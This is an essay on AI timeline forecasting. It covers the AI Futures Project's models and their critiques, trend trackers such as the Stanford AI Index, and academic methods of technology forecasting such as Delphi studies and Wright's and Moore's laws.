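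One version of the forecast extends METR's trend until the time horizon is long enough. If the horizon is now *h*, the coder needs a horizon of *H*, and each doubling takes *d* months, the wait is

*d × log₂(H / h) months*

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Suppose an AI coder needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year, to replace human engineers. The horizon then has to double log₂(2,000 / 12) ≈ 7.4 times. At four months per doubling, this takes about 30 months, until the summer of 2028. At seven months, the rate METR first reported, it takes about 52 months, until mid-2030. If the coder needs a horizon of ten working years instead of one, it takes 13 months longer at the faster rate and 23 months longer at the slower one.

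The project also allowed for "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Lifland's original setting made each doubling 10% shorter. If *r* is the ratio between one doubling time and the previous one (0.9 in this case), then *n* doublings take

*d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) months*

| From a 12-hour horizon | First doubling takes 4 months | First doubling takes 7 months |
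|---|---|---|
| To 2,000 hours, constant doubling time | 30 months | 52 months |
| To 2,000 hours, each doubling 10% shorter | 22 months | 38 months |
| To an infinite horizon, each doubling 10% shorter | 40 months | 70 months |

For each step after the superhuman coder, Lifland estimated how long people would take without AI, then divided that time by the speed-up from AI. In an example he gave from memory, people would need three years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher. If the coder makes research five times as fast, this step takes about seven months. The superhuman researcher then speeds up the next step even more. Lifland based the speed-ups partly on surveys, but he had only rough guesses for how long the steps would take without AI, which he calls the method's biggest weakness.

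### A curve that explodes

In June 2025 *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, argued that the superexponential curve was built to go to infinity whatever the data showed. As *n* grows, the wait for *n* doublings approaches *d* / (1 − *r*), which doesn't depend on the current horizon. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months whether AI can now do 12-hour tasks or only one-second tasks. Starting from one second instead of 12 hours delays the 2,000-hour threshold by only 15 months, compared with more than five years if the doubling time were constant.

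The original model gave superexponential growth a 45% weight, exponential growth another 45%, and slower growth 10%. Lifland thought growth was probably superexponential, but he knew that many people disagreed and that there might not be much evidence for it.

His main argument for growth faster than constant doubling is that AI will eventually be better than people at tasks of any length. Its time horizon will then be infinite, which constant doubling would never reach. He also expects each further increase in task length to require fewer new skills. Going from one-minute to five-minute tasks may require many separate skills, but an AI that can finish a 100-year project already knows how to plan and correct its mistakes, so a 500-year project should be a small step.

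This is a reasonable argument that the curve bends upwards at some point, but it doesn't show when. Lifland admitted that his belief in the bend wasn't very sensitive to past data. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, asked him whether someone with other intuitions could fit the same data and put the infinite horizon in 2045. Lifland replied that forecasts will unavoidably depend on intuitions until people can agree on a trend to extend. So titotal was right that the early date came largely from the choice of curve, although choosing constant doubling would also have been a judgment.

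In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published its full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which rejects most of the criticisms but admits "a few outright errors". In the version of the model based on time horizons, fixing the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had pointed out moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. That is a large correction for a model published to explain a scenario set in 2027. The project argues that the alternative to a model is pure intuition, and that intuition plus a model is better.

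The original model also overestimated how much AI would speed up research. It assumed that if AI doubled the pace of research at a given moment, software would keep improving twice as fast, even though new ideas get harder to find.

At the end of December the group released a new version, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which includes these diminishing returns, as Tom Davidson's takeoff model had. It projects the time horizon from growth in effective compute instead of calendar time. Spending on chips and researchers can't keep growing at today's rates into the 2030s, so if AGI hasn't arrived by then, it could take much longer. This is one reason the group's median forecasts are later than the years it considers most likely.

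The new model depends even more on the disputed curve, because Lifland now gives superexponential growth a 90% weight. He allows for a wide range of strengths, including growth barely faster than exponential. When one reader switched the model to ordinary exponential growth, it forecast an automated coder not until 2042.

The project also considered forecasting AGI by extrapolating AI companies' revenue. Revenue of $20 billion growing 4.1-fold a year would reach $100 trillion, close to the world's annual output, around the end of 2031. But revenue trends often change, and nobody knows how much revenue would indicate AGI. The group gives this method some weight in its overall forecasts, and in August 2026 it added revenue to the model as another way to set the threshold.

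### Later, then earlier

This table gives median forecast dates for AI that matches or beats leading human experts in nearly every kind of mental work. In April 2026 the group said only that its dates were now about a year and a half earlier, so the last row subtracts a year and a half from the January dates.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
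| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

After April 2025, Lifland moved his dates later, partly because of the corrections to the model and METR's finding that AI tools had slowed programmers down. Kokotajlo thought events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. Staff at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had studied the original models and expected slower progress. FutureSearch (2026) notes that both men drifted towards its position in 2025 and "snapped back" in early 2026.

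By then the group was forecasting an "automated coder", an AI that an AI company would prefer to its human engineers. This is a somewhat easier milestone than the superhuman coder because the AI needn't also be many times faster. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's revised data showed faster growth, so Kokotajlo changed his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland changed his to 4.5.

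Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the time horizon he thought an AI coder would need from three years to one. The lower threshold requires 1.6 fewer doublings, which take about six months at his new rate. Perhaps a third of the change in his forecast therefore came from lowering a threshold that nobody can measure. Faster growth in the time horizon was good evidence for the rest.

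In February 2026 the AI Futures Project (2026) compared *AI 2027* with events and estimated that progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In *AI 2027*, AI automates coding about two years after the scenario's publication. At 65% of that pace, this would take about three years, until 2028.

The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. The group's own estimates put the research speed-up from AI at only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and company revenue at 80%. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. But the scenario's intelligence explosion depends on AI speeding up research, not on sales, so the most important part of the forecast was the furthest behind in February.

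METR's report on Anthropic reversed that in November. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was now progressing about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. In August Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. Now everyone in the group thought one would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

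Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the group's model had given less than a 4% chance that a speed-up as large as the reported one would occur by November. To make a new forecast, the group kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure. The median date for the superhuman researcher in these simulations was February 2027, and it became later when the simulations also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. Filtering simulations this way works well if the world has followed an unlikely path that the model describes correctly, but less well if the model is wrong. The group looked for errors in the model and reached no strong conclusions.

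Zvi Mowshowitz thought people who moved their forecast dates this much should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing fast progress then. He also worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than as a real possibility.

These large changes are weaker evidence against the forecasters than they seem. In the interview, which he recorded before the November report, Lifland gave a 20% chance that an automated coder would arrive by about the end of 2027 and a 25% chance that it would arrive after the late 2030s. Anyone who took that range seriously would not have planned around his median. The changes are also a reason not to treat the 2027 date as settled, since the group moved its forecast a long way because of one report whose main evidence it couldn't see.

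### What a detailed story is good for

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his date for the possible end of humanity. They had compared the scenario's most likely year with a later median. Some had also mistaken results on the project's website for Kokotajlo's, although the project stated there that they used Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's median had moved only two or three years later. The newspapers were careless, but people are likely to read a scenario named after a year as a prediction of that year. Lifland accepts that the name drew more attention to the date than the group had expected.

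Each detail also makes a story less likely to come true as a whole. If ten independent details each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. Lifland gave just one detail of *AI 2027*, the AI's specific goals, a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. The group knew this and tried to get the main points right, such as the growing role of government. Lifland also says that a scenario makes the danger feel more real than an abstract argument does. That helps if people have neglected the danger, but a well-told story can make an unlikely future feel just as real.

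Kokotajlo considers *AI 2027* more speculative than his 2021 story. The 2021 story mostly extended ordinary trends, while *AI 2027* extends them for about two years and then describes an intelligence explosion, which nobody has ever seen. Naam thinks even the first two years or so are wrong, because *AI 2027* overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI could do.

Writing in detail can reveal problems that are easy to miss in a general argument. The group tried to write an ending in which the world slows down for long enough to make AI safe without relying on luck. They couldn't find a version whose politics seemed realistic, so in the published ending the slowdown lasts only a few months, which happens to be enough. A longer slowdown may still be possible, but its supporters need to explain how it could happen politically.

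The group compares its work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which help planners prepare even though no game predicts the war correctly. The comparison is only partly fair, because planners usually play a war game many times to see how the results vary, while *AI 2027* has one plot and two endings. The group offered thousands of dollars in prizes for alternative scenarios to fill this gap. Lifland was disappointed by the entries and by how little good work built on *AI 2027*, even though it had received far more publicity than he expected.

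*The practical value of flawed models*, a reply to titotal from outside the group, praises the critique but defends the use of imperfect forecasts. Its author had tried the model's code and set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because the curve looked suspicious. Letting readers reject an assumption and see how the forecast date changes is a good reason to publish a model, though few people who read only the story will do this.

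Even the co-authors disagree about when advanced AI will arrive. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives AI a 25% chance of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034. He prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's, partly because he can't fully follow Kokotajlo's argument that a shortage of compute won't slow progress in algorithms.

The project has since moved closer to advocacy. *AI 2027* describes itself as a prediction, not a recommendation, but its successor, *AI 2040: Plan A*, shows governments acting as the group hopes they will. The November forecast calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. People who want a pause may be tempted to predict early dates. The best evidence against this is that Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates later in the second half of 2025, although the change weakened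 their case and brought them unflattering headlines.

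## The Stanford AI Index and other trend trackers

Several organisations track how AI is developing and mostly leave the predictions to their readers, whereas the AI Futures Project predicts when advanced AI will arrive and argues for a policy. The trackers publish figures on research papers, investment, jobs, laws and test scores, among other things. They developed largely outside effective altruism, in universities, governments and business. The best known is Stanford University's AI Index, which has appeared nine times since 2017.

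### Who runs the AI Index

The AI Index began as part of AI100, a Stanford project to assess AI and its effects on society periodically for a hundred years. AI100 started in December 2014 and published its first report in September 2016, as Grosz and Stone explain in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Yoav Shoham, a Stanford computer scientist, wanted regular data as well. He thought people were "flying blind" when they discussed AI, according to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*. His first committee included Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI.

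The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) now publishes the Index, and an 18-member committee steers it. Six members joined in January, when Stanford HAI (2026) announced a larger committee with more expertise in medicine and ethics. Most committee members are academics, but five have posts at companies, including Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, and James Manyika of Google.

Stanford HAI relies on gifts, and its *AI Index Report* (2024) names five supporters: Google, OpenAI, the US National Science Foundation, the data company Quid and Open Philanthropy. Google and OpenAI make models that the Index compares, so the Index has ties to the industry even though HAI calls it independent. Those ties don't show that anyone has influenced the figures.

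### How a yearly edition comes together

The first edition divided most of its data into "how much", such as conference attendance and investment in start-ups, and "how good", such as how well computers could understand images (Stanford HAI, 2017, *The 2017 AI Index Report*). The latest, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), runs to more than 400 pages, with chapters on research, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and public opinion. A team of seven, six of them at Stanford, assembled it with help from many outside contributors. Much of its data comes from other organisations.

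| Measure | Figure in the 2026 edition | Main supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models released in 2025 | 59 American, 35 Chinese | Epoch AI |
| Private investment in AI in 2025 | $285.9 billion in the US, $12.4 billion in China | Quid |
| Organisations that use AI | 88% | McKinsey |
| Open-source AI projects | 5.6 million | GitHub |
| AI researchers and developers moving to the US | Down 89% since 2017 | Zeki |

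LinkedIn and the job-advert company Lightcast provide labour-market data. Benchmark scores come from public leaderboards and the companies that make the models.

The team also collects some data itself. To measure how much scientists use AI, it searched a database of journal articles on 20 March 2026 for terms such as "machine learning" and "neural network", one discipline at a time. Anyone with access to the database can repeat the search, but it is crude. In neuroscience, for example, "neural network" can mean a network of biological neurons, so the search may count papers that don't use AI.

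Compiling so many figures leads to mistakes. Stanford HAI reports that 42% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, are invalid. But its chart labels this figure "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty, so the share among all the questions should be much lower. Another chart lists Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from early 2024, as scoring over 90% on a 2025 maths competition, presumably a mistake for a much newer Gemini.

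A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition came out in April with scores from early in the year. A quantity that doubles every four months grows eightfold between one edition and the next.

### Three findings from 2026

Private investors put 23 times as much money into AI in the United States as in China in 2025, although this leaves out Chinese government funds. Even so, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026. HAI appears to take this figure from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena's scores work like chess ratings. A model that leads by *d* points should win a share of the votes equal to

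*1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))*

The top scores are about 1,500, so a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, which means voters should prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The percentage means little, because adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the lead to 1.6% without changing any votes.

AI's abilities were also very uneven. Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, working in ordinary language within the time limit. Yet the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks was correct only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026). Robots succeeded at only 12% of household tasks. These scores will have changed since, but they illustrate a problem with AI Impacts' strict definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to do every task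 better than people. A single lasting weakness could delay HLMI until long after AI had transformed mathematics.

The third finding is that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% from 2024, while the number of older developers kept growing. Studies had found that AI made people in software development and customer support 14–26% more productive. One would expect this difference between younger and older developers if AI were replacing beginners, but companies may also have hired fewer beginners for other reasons. Such a change is easy to miss in forecasts of GDP or total employment.

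### From a digital rights group to a ratings company

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, launched its AI Progress Measurement project in 2017. EFF complained that there was no single good place to see how well AI did on different problems. It also wanted to know which kinds of AI raised legal, political or safety questions that needed attention soon.

In *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, Eckersley and Nasser (2017) organised the results in a public notebook of text, data and code. They divided AI into problems, such as recognising images, and gave each problem one or more metrics, usually test scores, with a list of dated results for each metric. They also labelled problems by difficulty: "agi" for problems that most capable people could solve, "super" for problems that only the best people or organisations could solve, and "verysuper" for problems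 that no one could solve. One metric measured whether a single system could solve every other solved problem in the notebook, and they marked it unsolved.

EFF's design was closer to forecasting than the AI Index's, because it set out in advance what AI would have to do. But keeping it up to date was a lot of work. Eckersley and Nasser copied many results from papers by hand and wrote programs to collect others, and the notebook still lists dozens of image-recognition results that nobody imported. The project stopped after 2017. The AI Index has had a university, paid staff and regular donors to support it.

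The State of AI Report is a long annual slide deck by Nathan Benaich, who runs the venture capital firm Air Street Capital. He started it in 2018 with Ian Hogarth, another investor. Benaich invests in AI companies, which gives him a financial interest in the subject but also good reason to know which companies are doing well. Each edition ends with predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition marks them right or wrong.

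Our World in Data, a website that grew out of the economist Max Roser's work on global living standards, publishes charts that readers can adjust and download. Its AI pages mostly present other people's data, including Epoch AI's, with explanations for non-specialists. Roser has also written about AI timelines there, using AI Impacts' survey, Metaculus forecasts and Cotra's report.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, opened its AI Policy Observatory in 2020, the year after its members agreed on principles for AI. The observatory's main resource is a database of national AI policies, which officials can use to see what other governments have tried. It also collects press reports of harm from AI, so its count of incidents depends partly on how interested journalists are in the subject.

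Artificial Analysis is a company that tests AI models and ranks them by ability, price and speed. It publishes the main rankings free and sells more detailed data to businesses. Its customers are choosing a model to use now, so it updates its rankings as new models come out. It runs most of its tests itself, which makes its scores easier to compare than figures that developers obtained in different ways.

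### Describing and predicting

The early forecasting groups wrote largely for donors and people choosing careers. The AI Index is for policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the public. Few of them want the same thing, so it covers subjects such as school policies and hospital note-taking, which hardly affect anyone's forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. An education minister would find little use for Cotra's report, but could learn from Stanford HAI that only half of American middle and high schools have a policy on AI.

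Stanford HAI says that AI "is not plateauing. It is accelerating", but it doesn't give a probability that this will continue. On whether developers will run out of training text, it quotes Epoch AI's projection that this will happen between 2026 and 2032. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, welcomed the AI Index and the EFF project as signs of growing interest, but he also published specific predictions of his own in early 2017 and later checked them one by one. He kept them short-range so that he would soon learn how reliable he was. Benaich does much the same in the State of AI Report, so a trend tracker can also include forecasts.

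HAI avoids the risk of making embarrassing predictions, which may lead readers who distrust forecasters to trust its figures more. But anyone who uses the Index to plan for 2030 still has to make a forecast. They will probably extend the charts' trend lines mentally, without stating a probability or finding out later how accurate they were.

The specialist groups also produce more of their own evidence, such as Epoch AI's compute estimates, METR's task timings and the forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collects. Trackers, with the main exception of Artificial Analysis, mostly compile existing evidence, which lets them cover far more subjects.

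The trackers differ most in how they treat risk. The AI Index counts harm that has happened, and Stanford HAI found 362 documented AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. More people used AI in 2025 and more people were watching for problems, so the rise doesn't show that AI became more dangerous to use. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) adds that developers rarely report scores on safety and fairness tests, and that nobody has the standardised data needed to track privacy or fairness over time.

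Incident counts provide very little information about the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened, and that risk led many forecasters into the field. FRI can ask people to estimate the probability of extinction, but its experts and superforecasters never came close to agreeing. Disagreements about an incident count are easier to resolve because people can go through the list together.

### Shared money, people and data

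The trackers and the forecasting groups always overlapped to some extent. EFF launched its project in 2017 with support from Open Philanthropy, which had already given it $199,000 for AI work under Peter Eckersley (Open Philanthropy's *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts* (2016)). Eckersley and Nasser's notebook included Katja Grace's data on algorithms and a collection of results by Clark and Brundage. They also thanked Toby Ord and Dario Amodei for advice. In September 2021, Open Philanthropy gave the AI Index $78,000 from its budget for risks from advanced AI (Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — AI Index*).

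Clark was already working at an AI developer, OpenAI, when he served on the first AI Index committee. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) lists him as its co-director, with an affiliation to the OECD. He is still on the committee, now as a co-founder of Anthropic, whose progress METR has been trying to measure. Hogarth moved from the State of AI Report to the British government, where in 2023 he became the first chair of the taskforce that grew into its AI Safety Institute.

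The overlap in data is now even larger. The 2026 Index takes its figures on notable models from Epoch AI, and its contributors on public opinion include Connacher Murphy, who led the paper on FRI's monthly expert panel. If the same number appears in the AI Index, Our World in Data and Epoch AI's database, it may therefore come from a single estimate.

The Index's count of notable models also depends on Epoch AI, which picks the models by hand and keeps adding older ones it missed. The Index reports fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, but some of that drop could disappear as Epoch AI adds more models from 2025.

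Even shared data can confuse readers if the labels change. Stanford HAI writes that the computing power behind notable models has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, while Epoch AI says training compute for the largest language models grows fivefold. But elsewhere in the Index, 3.3 is the growth in the world's total stock of AI chips. The two rates are compatible. If training runs also last 1.4 times longer each year, a developer with a constant share of the world's chips could increase its training compute by

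*3.3 × 1.4 ≈ 4.6 times a year*

which is close to five.

### Can readers trust the scores?

Stanford HAI says in the AI Index that it assumes "that company-reported results are accurate", but it warns in the same chapter that models sometimes do worse in independent tests than their developers claimed, and that some may have seen the test questions during training. It mentions that critics accused Meta of using special versions of its Llama 4 model to climb a leaderboard. Meta disputed this.

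The best argument for using company-reported scores is that exaggeration matters much less for a long trend than for a ranking. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, about four percentage points separate the best model from the fifteenth, so slightly inflated scores could completely change the order. Inflation that small couldn't explain why AI agents went from completing 12% of a set of ordinary computer tasks to about 66%. A team of seven also can't retest every model, and omitting company figures would leave large gaps.

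However, the gap between a developer's score and an independent one is sometimes large. Epoch AI's FrontierMath score for the released version of o3 was less than half the score OpenAI had announced. HAI could solve much of this problem by marking the scores that outsiders have checked, because readers can't otherwise tell them from developers' claims.

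## Academic technology forecasting

Engineers and economists had been forecasting technology for more than sixty years when MIRI began collecting predictions about AI. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) dates modern technology forecasting to *Toward New Horizons*, a study of wartime technology by a committee under the engineer Theodore von Kármán. The field has had its own journal, *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, since 1969. Academics in this tradition studied the two methods that AI forecasters use most, asking experts and extending trends, and checked which old forecasts had been accurate.

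### The Delphi method

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s and 1960s to keep experts from following the most senior person or the best speaker in the room. The experts in a Delphi study never meet and don't know who else is taking part. Each one fills in a questionnaire, for example by estimating the year of some breakthrough. The organisers then send everyone the median and the range that contains the middle half of the answers, and ask them to reconsider. Anyone who stays outside that range has to explain why. The organisers pass on the reasons without names, collect replies and ask for new answers.

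Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) used the Delphi method to forecast scientific and technological breakthroughs. According to RAND, companies, governments and universities later published hundreds of Delphi studies, including some in the Soviet Union and Japan.

Nobody could yet tell whether the long-range forecasts were accurate. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reported 1968 experiments that tested the procedure on questions with known answers. Anonymous feedback usually made a group's estimates more accurate, while face-to-face discussion usually made them less accurate. But estimating a known fact is quite different from predicting a breakthrough decades away. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a critique that RAND itself published, called the method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. One danger is that people move towards the median because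 they have seen it, so agreement in the last round is weak evidence of accuracy. Tetlock's tournaments later addressed this problem by scoring every forecaster's accuracy.

In 2015 Muehlhauser proposed a Delphi-style study of AI timelines that would include people from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute alongside AI scientists who held very different views. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament came close to this. The gap between its experts and superforecasters persisted, which a single median for the whole group would have hidden.

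### Checking old forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. A panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, according to *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002). However, about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, which Albright attributed to sustained trends in those fields.

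In 2012, Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, did a much larger study of forecast accuracy for the US defence department. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech forecasting retrospective analysis and what it says about predicting technology* (2026), her team collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, found 2,092 of them specific enough to assess, and established the outcomes of 1,055. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than random guessing. Forecasts based on numerical trends did best, and short-range forecasts did better than longer-range ones.

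*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), a related study that Mullins co-wrote, found that experts' forecasts included the most events that actually happened, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when events would happen. The forecasts were as likely to give a date that was too late as one that was too early, which doesn't fit the common belief that people always expect new technology too soon.

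These results don't prove that extending trends is more accurate than asking experts the same question. People extend trends where they have good data, so the experts may have had harder questions. Forecasts about computers and robots were also more accurate than others, and the data don't show why. Mullins could only judge forecasts that named a clear event and a date.

Muehlhauser called Mullins's study the most exhaustive of its kind he had seen, and repeated its finding that forecasts based on trends are usually more accurate than expert judgment. Yet he gave very little weight to forecasts of human-level AI based on hardware trends. These positions are consistent because a hardware trend predicts only the price of computation. To forecast a date for human-level AI, someone also has to guess how much computation it needs, and that guess is an expert judgment.

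### How wrong can a trend be?

Moore's law, in the general form that economists use, holds that the cost of a technology falls by a steady percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far a forecast based on such a trend is likely to miss. They treated the trend as a random walk with drift,

*yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ*

where *yₜ* is the logarithm of the cost in year *t*, μ is the average yearly change and *nₜ* is a random shock. Shocks accumulate in this model. If a shortage of materials makes solar panels dearer this year, next year's change starts from the higher price instead of returning to the old line.

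The forecaster averages the last *m* yearly changes and extends them for τ years. In units of the variance of one year's shock, the variance of the forecast error is then roughly

*τ + τ²/m*

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated slope. With ten years of data, a forecast five years ahead has a variance of 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 units. A forecast 20 years ahead has a variance of 20 + 40 = 60, eight times as much, so its typical error is about 2.8 times as large. The share of variance that comes from future shocks falls from two-thirds in the short forecast to one-third in the long one, where most of the variance comes from the slope.

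The forecaster also has to estimate the size of the shocks, which multiplies the variance by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). This makes little difference with 30 years of data, but it triples the variance with four years. With three or fewer, the formula gives no usable answer.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with cost data on 66 technologies, keeping the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. They made 6,391 forecasts as if from various past dates, each looking up to 20 years ahead and using only the previous five yearly cost changes. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This suggests that years of faster or slower cost decline tend to cluster. After they corrected for this, their model gave solar panels about a 5% chance of costing more in 2030 than in 2013.

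Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, as these examples from the data show. The last column gives the factor by which costs typically departed from the trend in one year.

| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly fall in cost | Typical yearly shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% | 2.3 times |
| Hard disks | 20 | 44% | 1.4 times |
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 1.3 times |
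| Solar panels | 34 | 10% | 1.2 times |
| Milk (US) | 79 | 2% | 1.02 times |

Farmer and Lafond left 13 technologies out of their test, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. This weakens the test because a forecaster in the 1960s wouldn't have known to leave nuclear power out, so the results describe trends that people already know continued. But experts also did badly on nuclear power, underestimating its cost in the US by a factor of about three for decades.

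The formula would be useful for forecasting AI. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth of frontier training compute since 2020 is fourfold to sixfold a year. Over five more years, fourfold growth would multiply compute by about 1,000 and sixfold growth by about 7,800, so the high forecast is nearly eight times the low one. That range only covers uncertainty about the growth rate. If compute behaves like the technology costs Farmer and Lafond studied, then with six years of data, uncertainty about the growth rate adds 4.2 units of variance to the five-year forecast and future shocks add 5. Including both widens the range to about twentyfold, and runs of good or bad years would widen it further.

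METR's fastest trend starts in 2024, so it had only two years of data in January 2026. A forecaster could count in quarters instead of years, which gives eight changes to average, but then five years ahead is 20 steps and the variance is 20 + 50 = 70 units. The AI Futures Project gives wide ranges around its dates, but they come mostly from judgment. A record of how similar extrapolations had failed would have been a useful check on them.

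### Time or effort?

Theodore Wright proposed a different law in 1936, after studying the cost of aeroplanes. In Wright's law, costs fall because people learn by making things, so what matters is the total number made so far, *x*:

*cost = B × x^(−w)*

Here *B* and *w* are constants for each technology. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They also made forecasts from past dates and checked them against later data. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law was close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. The choice of technology mattered about ten times as much as the choice of law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also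 found only a slight advantage for Wright's law.

The two laws perform so similarly because production usually grows exponentially. Suppose total production grows tenfold and costs halve every decade. Costs then halve every ten years and also with every tenfold rise in production, so both laws fit the data perfectly. Their forecasts differ only if growth in production speeds up or slows down.

AI forecasters have the same problem with algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Epoch AI and the computing economics research group MIT FutureTech, measured progress against time and estimated that efficiency grew about 2.8 times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that growing compute, rather than time, may explain most of this growth. Developers' compute budgets have grown steadily, by 4.1 times a year.

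In a simple version of Wright's law, algorithmic efficiency depends only on compute. Annual growth of 4.1-fold in compute and 2.8-fold in algorithmic efficiency then implies that efficiency rises with compute to the power of 0.74, because 4.1^0.74 ≈ 2.8. If a chip shortage slowed compute growth to twofold a year, effective compute would grow 2 × 2^0.74 ≈ 3.3-fold a year, or about 37-fold in three years. If algorithmic efficiency depended on time instead, effective compute would still grow 2 × 2.8 = 5.6-fold a year, or about 180-fold in three years. Cotra's model multiplied compute by algorithmic progress as if the two were independent, so it would not account for a slowdown in algorithmic progress caused by slower compute growth.

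### Where the two fields met

Most of the contact between academic technology forecasting and AI forecasting came through a few people and papers. In 2011 *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* published a survey on human-level AI by Seth Baum and colleagues. AI Impacts' 2016 survey appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, and the *International Journal of Forecasting* published results from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament.

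Ross Gruetzemacher, then at Auburn University, tried to connect the fields more directly. In *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used Delphi to decide what researchers should study. They invited 32 experts in economics, technology forecasting and AI forecasting. Fifteen of them suggested questions and methods, and 12 of those 15 then rated the suggestions from 1 to 5.

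| Method | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Combining statistics and judgment | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Extending trends | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Observing AI labs from inside | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Delphi | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Prediction markets | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Forecasting tournaments | 3.0 | 3.9 |

Effective altruist funders later gave the Forecasting Research Institute a lot of money for tournaments, the lowest-rated method in this table. Only six to eight people rated the importance of each method, so the low rating isn't strong evidence that the money should have gone elsewhere. The experts' other priorities have held up well. They gave their highest importance rating, 4.6, to working out how to check forecasts of AI progress, and six years later METR observed an AI lab from inside. They also wanted to know how well long-term AI forecasting can work, but considered that the least feasible question to answer.

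### Why they stayed apart

Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that the leading journal in technology forecasting had published few broad studies of AI. They suggested that AI is harder to model than other technologies because it has so many uses and nobody agrees on how to measure it. Farmer and Lafond's method needs a stable unit, such as dollars per kilowatt-hour, and human-level AI doesn't have one. Progress in computer chess can be measured by the programs' ratings. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extrapolated those ratings from 1965 onward and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion in 1997. Farmer and Lafond's formula would also have predicted a small error, because the forecast was for only two years ahead and used thirty years of data.

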